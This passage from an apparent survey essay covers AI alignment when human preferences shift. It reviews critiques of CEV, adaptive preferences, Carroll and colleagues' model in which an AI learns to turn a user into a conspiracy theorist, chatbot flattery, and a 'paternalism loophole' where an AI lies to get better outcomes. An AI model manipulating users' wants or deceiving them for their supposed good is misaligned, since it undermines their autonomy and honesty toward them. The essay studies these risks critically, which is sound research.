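Recent critics mostly focus on disagreements between people. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome...*, say that CEV depends on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that people would agree if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability. They doubt this because some disagreements persist even among educated and well-informed people. They would rather have AI help people live with their differences through local norms and institutions.

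The criticism is partly fair, because CEV needs enough agreement to act on. But Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that there was a single moral theory for everyone to find, and he allowed that humanity might not want anything coherent. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that careful versions treat uncertainty as a reason for caution. Their alternative helps when neighbours disagree about marriage, but not when one person has to decide which of their possible selves to listen to.

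Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because its only standard is what people would want. An AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humans would approve of being deceived for their own good. They propose that AI should instead aim to be competent, within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that stay the same when people's wants change. But an honest and competent AI could help the single person marry or help them stay single, so the proposal doesn't settle choices like this.

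*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) comes closer to the problem, arguing that if people's preferences depend on how an AI operates, satisfying their revealed preferences shapes people rather than serving them. CEV uses extrapolated preferences instead, but this helps only if those don't also depend on the AI. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint to extrapolate to. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) includes a test of whether people would endorse how things went, judged by the preferences they end up with. Both of the philosopher's possible lives would pass, and both of the single person's would fail unless the test allowed for some dissatisfaction.

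## What happens when an AI can change the wants it is meant to satisfy?

Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, illustrates two ways to satisfy a person's preferences with Ann, who has a banana but would prefer an apple. Someone could give her the apple or make her prefer the banana. The nurse's wants changed as a side effect of her promotion, but a persuasive AI could change people's wants directly, and might learn to do so because it is easier than giving them what they already want.

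AI can already change what people think. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy. In another experiment, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. These experiments measured opinions and beliefs, not what people want from life, but wants often depend on beliefs.

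### When changing the want seems right

Zinke argues from preference utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that best satisfies people's preferences overall. On this view, it is sometimes right to change a preference. If a teenager longs to be a pop star but sings terribly, her parents could interest her in painting. If a couple can afford only one honeymoon, and one wants the sea and the other the mountains, they can both get what they want only if one changes their mind. But if someone is starving, we should give him food rather than persuade him to want to die.

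People's wish that no one interfere with their wants doesn't protect them from an AI that counts only satisfied preferences and can change them all. Zinke points out that this wish is also a preference, so someone who cares only about satisfied preferences could change it first.

Zinke considers a rule that would block this: satisfy people's existing preferences, and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. The rule works well for the singer and the starving man. But the reason to follow it seems to be respect for people's autonomy, and preference utilitarianism values only satisfied preferences.

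### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes* (1982), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to explain adaptive preferences. He asked why, if the options people have already shape their wants, those wants should decide how a society shares things out. If only wants count, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, since he thinks they are sour.

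In his later book *Sour Grapes*, Elster found two faults with this. If people's wants adapted without limit, people would be satisfied whatever we did, so we couldn't use their wants to decide what to do. It also seems wrong that satisfying an adapted want is good enough, because the fox in the fable would have been better off with the grapes.

Amartya Sen, an economist, and Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher, raised the same worry about poverty and the position of women. People who have gone without schooling or medical care all their lives may not want them much, and may say they are content. A government that based its spending on what people want would then spend the least on those who had the least. The slum-dwellers who stopped wanting a better house after losing the TECHO lottery may be an example.

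In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2018) replies that if such preferences are a problem, it can't be because they are adaptive. Someone who moves inland and takes up hill-walking in place of surfing has adapted to what is available, and few people would find that worrying. Conversely, a rich man might prefer to live on bread and water because a cult leader persuaded him to. His preference is worrying even though he could afford any food he liked and so hasn't adapted to a lack of options. An AI could influence someone in the same way without taking away any of their options, so looking only for adaptation would miss that influence.

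Others try to separate good adaptations from bad ones. Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that the test is how the person appraises the preference. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies to Dorsey that some of these preferences involve a specific mistake, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind the new preference. The fox, for example, might go on avoiding sour fruit but stretch "sour" to cover any fruit he can't reach. Bruckner's test works well when nobody interferes with the appraisal, but an AI that can make someone content with less may also be able to make them approve of being content.

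### The desire machine

*The Desire Machine* describes the extreme case. Whereas Robert Nozick's experience machine simulates whatever people want, the desire machine leaves the world as it is and alters people's brains so that they want everything that actually happens. Nothing frustrates them any more, but they also lose any reason to act and become lethargic.

Most people would think it bad for someone to enter this machine. But if a person's good consists in having satisfied desires, it is hard to say why, since everyone who comes out has only satisfied desires.

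One answer is to judge a change in desires by the desires the person had before it. That rules out the machine, but it also rules out most of the changes in desire that come with growing up. By this standard, a five-year-old who wants to be an astronaut would be making a mistake if they stopped wanting that. If we judge by the later desires instead, the easier a desire is to satisfy, the better it is to acquire. It would then be better to want to do woodworking than to want to go to Mars, and best to want whatever already happens.

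A defender of desire theories could say that desires should change only in ways that make them fit together better, and that the machine's changes are too sudden to count as this kind of change. But an adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of a five-year-old's, and someone with no desires is perfectly coherent. The reply also shows at most that people shouldn't enter the machine, not that someone who spent their whole life in it would be badly off.

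*The Desire Machine* proposes that some things are more worth wanting than others, and that satisfying a desire does a person more good the more fitting it is:

well-being = the sum of (how fitting each satisfied desire is × how much satisfying it would otherwise count)

Suppose the machine gives someone ten satisfied desires of equal strength, each with a fittingness of 0.1. Their well-being is 10 × 0.1 = 1. Someone outside the machine with three satisfied desires of the same strength, each with a fittingness of 0.8, has a well-being of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. What is fitting can vary between individuals. For example, dog food is worth wanting for a dog but not for its owner.

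This explains what is wrong with the machine, but it requires giving up the idea that a person's good depends only on what they want. An AI would need to know which desires are fitting before it could use the formula.

### When is contentment evidence?

An AI company might defend its product by pointing out that users are happy with how their lives have turned out. Whether this is good evidence depends on how content they would have been if things had turned out badly. A standard rule of probability makes this exact:

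odds that the outcome was good, given contentment = odds beforehand × (chance of contentment if good ÷ chance of contentment if bad)

Suppose an outcome is equally likely to be good or bad for someone, and 90% of people are content after a good outcome but only 30% after a bad one. Learning that someone is content raises the odds that their outcome was good to 3 to 1. Now suppose an AI persuades people so well that 90% are content after a bad outcome too. The odds then stay even, so we learn nothing about the outcome from their contentment. This calculation assumes that an outcome can be bad for someone who is content with it, as Elster thinks it was for the fox.

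We should still listen to people whose wants have changed. Patients who rate life with a disability higher than outsiders do may know something that outsiders don't. Contentment is better evidence that a person is doing well when they know what the alternative was like, when the contentment lasts after the influence has stopped, and when it survives learning how the influence worked. If a user would be furious to learn that an AI had spent a year lowering their expectations, their satisfaction is weak evidence that the AI served them well.

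### A model of changing preferences

AI researchers usually train a system to maximise a reward that stands for what people want, and assume that the wants stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave later researchers a way to study what happens when this assumption is false. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step, and added a person whose preferences can change. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* has five parts:

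M = ⟨*S*, *Θ*, *A*, *T*, *R*_θ⟩

- *S* is the set of states the world can be in.
- *Θ* (theta) is the set of states the person's mind can be in. Each one, written *θ*, covers whatever affects how they judge things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the AI.
- *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*) is the probability that action *a*, taken when the world is in state *s* and the mind in state *θ*, leads to world state *s*′ and mental state *θ*′.
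- *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is how good that step is according to someone in mental state *θ*.

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, while this one has a reward function for each mental state. Each function can be used to evaluate any step, including steps the person takes in a different mental state. Bykvist's grids work the same way. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no way of acting is best by the reward functions of all the mental states the person could reach.

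A change in *θ* isn't always a change in what someone fundamentally wants. A person who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another, and a simple learning method might record this as a new preference. Carroll and colleagues accept that researchers should separate such cases from fundamental changes where they can, but doubt that anyone can do it completely.

#### Bob and the conspiracy theories

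In their main example, an AI can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. Seeing the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone for a step turns him back. His two selves judge the AI's actions like this:

| | AI leaves him alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI adds up how Bob judges each step at the time. Over *H* steps, leaving him alone earns 10*H*. Showing him conspiracy theories every time costs 100 on the first step, while he still hates it, and earns 100 on each later step:

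−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100*H* − 200

| Steps | Leaving Bob alone | Showing him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

If the AI plans over three or more steps, it does best by turning Bob into someone he would now hate to be, even if nobody programmed it to manipulate him.

Even if Bob's objection were −1,000 instead of −100, influencing him would still give the AI a higher total score from the thirteenth step onward. Bob could try to scale his objection to how long the AI will be around, but his conspiracy-minded self could raise his own ratings in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

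We also can't tell from the numbers that the AI is doing something wrong. Carroll and colleagues give the same payoffs as Bob's to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she hates until she is energised, and then she is glad of the nudges. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone. No rule based only on the payoffs and on how minds change can recommend both.

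In another of their examples, the AI influences the person even though both the original self and the influenced self would rather be left alone. The original self rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while the influenced self rates them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, leaving the person alone scores 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. This is like the emigration case, in which Bykvist preferred the life that the person would favour more while living it. Carroll and colleagues think the AI should respect the choice both selves agree on.

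#### Derek the poet

Judging everything by the person's initial preferences can fail as a remedy, even though it means the AI gains nothing by making the person easier to please. Carroll and colleagues show why with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI could motivate him to, but once he became a poet, he would dislike the life and rate each step of it at −10. An AI that goes by his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him. After ten steps, his ratings at the time add up to −100, but they don't affect what the AI does.

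The AI changes Derek's preferences without aiming to, because getting the outcome he first wanted changes what he wants, as with Bykvist's single person who wants to marry. Ignoring people's future preferences removes one reason for an AI to influence those preferences, but it can still change them unintentionally.

It isn't obvious that the AI has wronged Derek, since he wanted to be a poet even if it wouldn't make him happy. That desire may be what Bykvist calls a personal ideal, which doesn't depend on whether the person will still hold it later. But a friend who saw Derek miserable at his desk would at least ask whether he wanted to stop, and this AI has no reason to ask.

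An AI that goes by people's initial preferences can also lock them into those preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts serving him, it will keep him that way, and persuade him again if he starts to doubt. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned what a patient wanted on the first day might keep encouraging the unhealthy thoughts he approved of then.

### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

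Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could have when preferences change. Each either leads to influence that seems wrong in some case or rules out too much.

| Objective | How the AI judges what it does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's preferences at that step | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | Every step by the preferences the person ends up with | Influences Bob even if there is only one step |
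| Initial reward | Every step by the preferences the person started with | Locks people in, and makes Derek a poet who hates it |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had without the AI | Can't help people improve on those preferences, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but preferences must develop as they would have without the AI | Often leaves the AI doing nothing |
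| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by present preferences | Still shows people clickbait, and can't plan |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of preferences chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose it, and the AI can still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Only actions that no possible self likes less than inaction | Inaction may be all that is left |

Some of these objectives resemble those companies already use to train AI. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time is close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbots that learn from people's ratings are closer to final reward, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may be why such chatbots flatter people. These comparisons simplify how the systems work, but they help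 show where an incentive to influence people could come from.

Making an AI plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. It would stop the AI from trying to convert Bob, since that increases its reward only from the third step. But it could encourage clickbait, which increases reward immediately and reduces it later, when users stop trusting the recommendations. YouTube tried planning further ahead partly to avoid this.

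Suppose a person has two possible sets of preferences, the AI can move them permanently from the first to the second, and its actions otherwise have predictable results. Carroll and colleagues prove that if the best average reward is higher after the move than without it, a real-time AI that plans far enough ahead will always make the move. When the gain is temporary, planning further ahead can remove the incentive. In one of their examples, influence becomes possible when the AI plans two steps ahead, but it only increases the AI's total reward when the AI plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead, and no longer does so at 16.

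#### Why CEV doesn't escape

Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward, meaning that the AI judges its actions by one set of preferences, written *θ\**, however people's actual preferences change. Here, *θ\** is the set of preferences people would have under Yudkowsky's ideal conditions.

This would stop the AI from converting Bob if his idealized self disapproves. But serving *θ\** doesn't ensure that the person keeps those preferences, because the life *θ\** ranks highest may turn the person against them. If an idealized Derek still wanted above all to be a poet, the AI would make him one, and he would come to hate it.

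A defender of CEV could reply that a wise Derek would count being miserable against becoming a poet, so the AI would leave him alone. That depends on Derek's idealized preferences, and some people would choose art over happiness even after thinking hard. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't directly represent wishes about which preferences to have. Such wishes might settle some of these cases, if they didn't change along with the person's other preferences.

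Choosing *θ\** is the harder part, because mathematics can't determine which standard the designer should use. Once the designer has decided how to judge every possible history, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a single fixed reward, and what the AI should do follows mathematically. Carroll and colleagues prove this by having the state record everything that has happened so far and giving the whole reward at the end.

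#### Why agreement can mean doing nothing

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, avoids picking one self. A way of acting, *π*, is *unambiguously desirable* if every mental state the person could reach expects it to be at least as good as the AI doing nothing:

EU_θ(*π*) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every *θ* in *Θ*

EU_θ is the total reward that the self *θ* expects. Among the actions that pass, the AI picks one where any other passing action that is better for one self is worse for another. It can still influence people, as a good teacher does, but only if none of their possible selves would rather it had done nothing.

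Showing Bob any conspiracy theories makes things worse by his present self's standards, so the AI does nothing, which seems right. But Diana's tired self has the same veto, so her trainer never nudges her. The single person in Bykvist's example gets no help with marrying either, because the married self would object. When possible selves disagree sharply, the rule favours whatever would have happened without intervention.

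It can also be unclear what "doing nothing" means, since a news feed, for example, has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as the default, but they admit this is somewhat arbitrary. If a company made clickbait the default, switching to ordinary news would need the approval of every self, including the one that likes clickbait.

### When everyone has an AI

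Bob's AI changes him because a different Bob is easier to please. Tomašev and colleagues model a society in which personal AIs have the opposite effect and hold people to the values they used to have. Each AI builds a picture of its user's values from past behaviour, and the user's values drift towards that picture as they rely on it. For one person, ignoring friends and random changes, the model is:

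change in *V* = *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

change in *M* = *λ*(*V* − *M*)

*V* stands for the user's values, *M* for the AI's picture of them, and *E* for the values that best suit current conditions. The strength of the AI's pull is *α*, the speed at which the user learns from experience is *w*, and the speed at which the AI updates its picture is *λ*. If conditions change at a steady rate, the user ends up a fixed time behind them:

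steps behind = (*α* + *λ*) ÷ (*λ* × *w*)

With the researchers' usual settings, *w* is 0.05 and *α* and *λ* are both 0.1. The user is then 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the AI had no pull. If the AI updated five times as fast, the lag would fall to 24. In this model, any pull of fixed, positive strength adds to the lag.

When users and the AI go out of date together, users may not notice, because they judge the AI by how well it matches them, not by how well either suits the world. They keep using it heavily, which Tomašev and colleagues call a *trust trap*. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape.

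The effect can also spread to institutions. If laws and customs follow what most people value, then people who change slowly make institutions change slowly too. The model gives the speed of change as:

speed = outside pressure for change ÷ (1 + (*k* ÷ *w*)(1 + *α* ÷ *λ*))

Here *k* is how strongly institutions follow public opinion. If *k* is also 0.05, society changes half as fast as the outside pressure when the AIs have no pull, and a third as fast with the usual settings. Tomašev and colleagues call this *double stagnation*.

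They also study groups whose circumstances call for different values. When people influence one another strongly enough, everyone moves to the average. Two groups that would do best at +1 and −1 both end up at 0, which suits neither. Personal AIs don't change where people end up in this calculation, because conditions stay fixed and each AI eventually catches up with its user. But if developers build the same values into every AI, they add a separate pull towards uniformity.

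These results come from equations and simulated people, and they depend heavily on the assumption that some values suit current conditions best. If a society were becoming crueller, an AI that held people to their older values might protect them, but in the model this would count as a failure to adapt. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that resisting social change can be morally necessary, and they don't claim that the best-suited values are the right ones.

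The proposed remedy is for the AI to influence its user's values less, and update its model of the user faster, when those values lag behind changed conditions. In the simulations, this lets people recover from a sudden change. But the AI has to measure how far the user's values are from the ones that suit the new conditions, so somebody must first decide which values those are. Proposals such as *Constructive Alignment* focus instead on how an AI may shape the way people's preferences develop.

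## What should an AI that serves idealized preferences do?

Each of the eight formal objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared gives a bad answer in at least one situation, but an AI that advises people still needs a way to decide what to do. Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested several policies developers could adopt. Applying them to the same three people helps show where they differ.

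### Three people who ask for help

Suppose a tenant has a flat of 50 square metres and wants one of 70. Within two years of moving to any larger or smaller flat, she will again want 20 square metres more than she has. She is an extreme case because she adapts completely, whereas the people in van Praag's data kept nearly half the benefit of a higher income.

Bykvist's single person wants to marry. They will prefer being single if they marry, and being married if they stay single.

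A retired teacher is lonely and wants friends. An AI could help him find some, which would take months and involve awkward evenings. Or it could be such good company that he stops wanting friends and is content to chat with it.

The table shows what an AI would do for each of them under eight policies.

| Policy | Tenant who always wants more space | Single person who will prefer the other life | Teacher who could be content with less |
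|---|---|---|---|
| Serve present informed preferences | Tells her what to expect, then helps her move if she still wants to | Helps them marry, then helps them divorce | Helps him find friends, unless his wish for them fades first |
| Judge each life by the person living it | Has no reason to prefer any flat | Helps them marry | Makes him content with chatting, if he would like that life more |
| Act only where possible selves agree | Supports every move to a larger flat | Does nothing | Doesn't lower his wants, but may not help him either |
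| Try things out and ask again | Raises her standard during the trial | Switches them back and forth | Works only if the trial includes time without the AI |
| Require later endorsement and limit influence | May reject every flat | May reject both lives | Prevents a large fall in his wish for friends |
| Follow a standard of well-being | Advises against moving if it would harm her health or family life | Has no answer if both lives would go equally well | Helps him find friends |
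| Follow the standards of a good assistant | Informs her and respects her decision | Explains the choice and leaves it to them | Helps him find friends without manipulating him |
| Follow standards of conduct | Gives honest help with any move | Gives honest help with either life | Doesn't lie to him, but may still replace his friends |

### Choosing a self, or waiting for agreement

Serving present informed preferences means helping the person who is asking achieve the goals they have now. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a partial solution. If someone's preferences change only because they learn about the world or their own tastes, an AI can aim for what they would want once they had learned it.

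This works well for the tenant because it gives her information she didn't have when she asked. The AI can tell her that she will probably want 90 square metres once she has 70. She may then decide that the larger flat isn't worth the rent, or she may still want room for a piano, regardless of how she feels in two years.

The single person already knows that they will want to be single again once they marry. If they want to marry regardless of how they will feel later, the AI helps them marry. After the wedding their present preference is to be single, so the AI helps them divorce. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences need not become more informed or more rational when someone's values drift or they deliberately adopt new ones, so the AI can't choose between the old and new preferences by asking what the person would want with better information.

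The teacher wants friends when he thinks about it, but on most evenings he would rather chat. After a year of chatting, he may no longer want friends even when he thinks about it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that an AI that optimizes for people's current preferences may shift those preferences in undesirable ways. The developer could prevent this by having the AI always serve the preferences the teacher had on the first day, but an AI with that rule would also keep Derek writing poetry long after he had come to hate it.

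Bykvist's alternative is to judge each life by how much the person would favour it while living it. Given his numbers, an AI that used this standard would help with the wedding.

The tenant gets a worse answer. If her feelings about a flat depend only on how far it falls short of what she wants, she would end up equally dissatisfied with 50 square metres and with 90. The AI would then have no reason to help her move to the larger flat, or to object if her landlord moved her into 30 square metres, since she would soon want only 50. If she adapted only partially, as in van Praag's data, she would be somewhat less dissatisfied with the larger flat.

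This policy can be dangerous for the teacher. Suppose he would favour a life with friends by 7 points and a life of contented chatting by 8. Under it, the AI should make him content with chatting. Bykvist could reply that only autonomous preferences count, and that the AI would have undermined the teacher's autonomy. The AI would then need a test of autonomy, and the teacher's protection would depend mostly on that test.

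Pettigrew's proposal to average a person's present and future preferences would give some weight to the teacher's wish for friends, but somebody would have to decide how much. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that averaging treats someone as a collection of moments and ignores what makes them a single person over time.

Under Carroll and colleagues' rule, the AI avoids choosing between a person's possible selves by acting only when none of them would rather it had done nothing. But this rule doesn't stop the tenant from wanting a larger flat after each move. When she has 50 square metres she prefers 70, and once she has 70 she still prefers that to 50. All her possible selves approve of the move, and they will approve of the next one too. After three moves she has 110 square metres, wants 130, and pays much more rent. The AI would stop only if her selves also agreed that she could spend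 the money better.

The single person again gets no help. The teacher's present self can stop the AI from lowering his wish for friends, but the self who is content with chatting also has a veto, and might find new friends a nuisance.

### Trying things out

People who are unsure what they will want often rent before they buy or live together before they marry. An AI could encourage this by suggesting small, reversible steps and asking people after each one what they want now. Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open where people have not yet decided has a similar aim. *Constructive Alignment* argues that when an AI is unsure what someone wants, or finds that their preferences conflict or keep changing, it should preserve their options instead of committing them to one. These options include the ability to form new beliefs and preferences, so it is not enough for the AI to keep every choice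 available if it has made the person unwilling to take any but one.

A trial has to last long enough for the early pleasure to fade, which can take two years or more, as it did for the German newlyweds and the families in TECHO houses. If the tenant rents a larger flat for three months, she will probably learn only how much she enjoys it while it is new.

If she rents it for two years, she will get used to it, and moving back to 50 square metres would feel like a loss, just as selling five sets of encyclopedias disappointed the seller who had recently sold twelve. She could move back, but her standard would not immediately fall. The AI could suggest that she first try a smaller change, such as getting rid of some furniture or spending the extra rent on something else for a few months.

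Trials help the single person even less. Living with a partner might not produce the perfectionist ideas they would adopt once married, so they could enjoy the trial and still regret the wedding. If the trial did produce those ideas, they would want to leave, and then want to return. Whether they ended up married or single would depend on when the AI stopped helping them switch. Divorce wouldn't restore their original position either, especially if they had children.

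The teacher's trial could be misleading. If the AI keeps him company for a month and then asks whether he is happy with the arrangement, he may well say yes. A better trial would also have him join a walking group, so that he could compare the two. He would then spend a few weeks without the AI before anyone asked him what he wanted. His answer would still reflect the experience, but the AI would not be influencing him as he gave it.

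#### When answers change anyway

Asking again helps only if the AI can tell a changed preference from an inconsistent answer. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) studied how hard this is. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The researchers described each patient by eight facts, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain, how long they had waited, how much they drank and whether they had committed violent crimes.

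Each session had 60 choices. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the facts in a different order and the patients sometimes on opposite sides of the screen, to make the pairs harder to recognise. The study had up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. The researchers analysed data from the 404 of the 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

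On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were evenly balanced. Participants changed their answers more often if they considered more facts and, to a smaller extent, if they took longer to decide, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the changes.

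To see whether people were changing how they decided, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. The researchers then divided people by how consistent their answers were and how stable their models were:

| Answers | Models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Stable | 147 | They relied more on the fact that mattered most to them |
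| Consistent | Unstable | 49 | The same, but they began by using more facts |
| Inconsistent | Stable | 55 | They used many facts throughout, with little change |
| Inconsistent | Unstable | 153 | They kept changing how much each fact mattered |

The researchers also trained AI models to predict people's choices. When they trained a separate neural network on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for inconsistent, unstable people than for consistent, stable ones. When they instead fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers together, the difference was only 5 points, but this model made more errors than the individual models in all four groups. For the least stable people, the individual models also got worse over time in three of the four tests, depending on which session the researchers had used for training.

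It isn't clear whether an AI should follow people's earlier or later answers. People who came to rely on fewer facts may have worked out what they cared about, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, which would make their earlier ones better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which happened, and that researchers should ask people for their reasons.

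Asking the same question several times can remove noise, but it can also hide a real change. Suppose someone gives an untypical answer one time in five, at random. An AI that asks once gets the wrong impression 20% of the time. If it asks three times and goes by the majority, the chance of being wrong is:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

This is about half the original risk. But if the person has really changed their mind before the third question, the majority will usually still reflect their old preference, because two of the three answers came before the change. An AI that gives older answers less weight will notice the change sooner, but it will make more mistakes about people who haven't changed.

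The participants were members of the public judging imaginary patients, and none of them got anything they had wanted, so the study can't show how much satisfying a want changes it. But it does suggest that an AI shouldn't conclude from one changed answer that a person's preference has reversed, especially when the original choice was close.

### Limiting how an AI may change people

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that AI will inevitably influence what people want, and that this is not always bad. The paper describes preferences as having layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of someone's identity, and general values. An AI should try to improve a person's well-being, but only in ways that meet several conditions:

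- *Inner coherence.* The AI should not cause too much conflict between the layers.
- *Reflective endorsement.* Judged by the preferences they end up with, the person should not strongly wish that things had gone some other way that was readily available.
- *Bounded influence.* The AI should not move the person's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have been.
- *Epistemic integrity.* The AI should not worsen factual mistakes that affect what the person wants. This does not cover moral disagreements.
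- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less sure the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should preserve their options.

The limit on influence is the most distinctive of these. It compares the person's expected preferences with the AI and under some baseline, such as having no AI, and adds up the differences over time:

total influence = the sum, over each period, of the distance between the two sets of preferences

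The total must stay within a budget, and there is also a cap on the distance in any one period.

Suppose the teacher's wish for friends scores 8 out of 10 and would stay there without the AI. With the AI, it falls by 0.1 every month. The monthly distances from 8 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, which add up to 4.5 after nine months and 5.5 after ten. If the budget is 5, the AI exceeds it in the tenth month. Holding the score steady after the ninth month would still exceed the budget, because another month at a distance of 0.9 would bring the total to 5.4. To stay within the budget, the AI has to help his wish for friends recover or weaken it less from the start.

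This protects him better than a rule against sudden changes, which an AI could evade by changing him slowly. But the sum also counts changes that people welcome. If an AI helped someone love music half a point more for the rest of their life, that change alone would use up a budget of 5 in ten months. A developer could choose a larger budget, but that would also allow more of the influence the limit is meant to prevent.

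The result also depends on the baseline. If the teacher would have given up on friends without an AI, an AI that lets him give up has no measured influence on him. *Constructive Alignment* recognises this problem. In education, for example, the baseline might need to be a good human tutor, and leaving people alone is a poor standard when their lives already involve addiction, discrimination or violence. Choosing the baseline therefore means deciding how people's preferences ought to develop.

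The later endorsement test doesn't work for the tenant. After each move she would prefer a still larger flat, so the move fails the test if one is available. Staying where she is fails too. The inner coherence condition is more useful. The paper gives the example of someone who earns money to support their family but whose work leaves too little time for them. If the tenant wants more room for her children but would have to work every evening to pay for it, the AI could point out the conflict and help her find a different goal.

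Even tolerating some regret doesn't break the tie for the single person. With Bykvist's numbers, each self would prefer the other life by the same amount. If the two selves' points are comparable, any tolerance that allows one life also allows the other.

The paper leaves developers to decide how to measure distances between preferences and how strict each limit should be. It recommends stronger requirements for systems that stay with people for a long time, adapt to them or influence them heavily. The teacher's companion would need much tighter limits than a program that suggests a recipe once.

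### Standards instead of preferences

If what people want depends so much on the AI, developers could instead judge the AI by the standards of its role, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence but shouldn't be the final target. They also think common training methods already rely on such standards. The people who rate a chatbot's answers for training usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless and truthful, rather than report what they want for themselves.

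The relevant role for a general-purpose AI is that of a good assistant, which doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that what they want in one situation carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it recognises this, gives the person the information they need and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. It also lets their values develop without manipulating or restricting them, and takes other people's interests into account. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think everyone affected should have a say in setting these standards.

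This seems the most sensible way to treat the single person. The AI can explain that whichever life they choose, they will probably prefer the other, help them think about how much that matters, and then help with whatever they decide, although this doesn't solve their problem. The advice is less complete for the teacher. An assistant that mustn't manipulate him still needs to recognize when pleasant company becomes manipulation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes in values.

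*Positive Alignment* proposes that AI should actively support human flourishing, which includes health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, partly because people often prefer things that aren't good for them, such as flattery over the truth. This standard handles the teacher's case well, because close relationships still count even if he stops wanting them. It could also lead an AI to warn the tenant that a long commute from a larger flat might damage her health. It doesn't settle the single person's case if both lives would contain equal health, meaning and friendship.

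An obvious danger is that a company will decide what a good life is and have its AI push everyone towards it. The authors therefore want users and communities to choose what the AI promotes, and they distinguish guidance people have agreed to from goals others impose on them. Some people might prefer an AI that simply follows instructions.

But giving users this control brings the original problem back. Suppose the teacher asks the AI in January to keep encouraging him to meet people. By December he is content with chatting and tells it to stop. If the AI obeys, his January request protects him only while he still wants friends. If it keeps encouraging him, it holds him to a goal he no longer has. He could ask in January for a few reminders that continue even if he later objects, but he might reasonably resent this in December.

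Kazeev and Phan focus on results and conduct. They want developers to judge advice by whether it achieves the user's goal, not by whether the user likes it. A business plan, for example, should lead to a successful business. If the teacher's goal is to have friends, an AI that only kept him company would have failed, however much he enjoyed it. This test works only if the goal is fixed in advance. Otherwise, the AI could pass by changing his goal to having someone to talk to.

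Lying may also help an AI that aims for good results. It could exaggerate how friendly the walking group is to get the teacher to go, or tell the tenant that the larger flat is damp to save her from another pointless move. Kazeev and Phan call this the paternalism loophole. They propose treating honesty as a limit on what the AI may do, so that it can't be dishonest to get a better result. The AI could still choose which facts to emphasise, as an honest doctor might.

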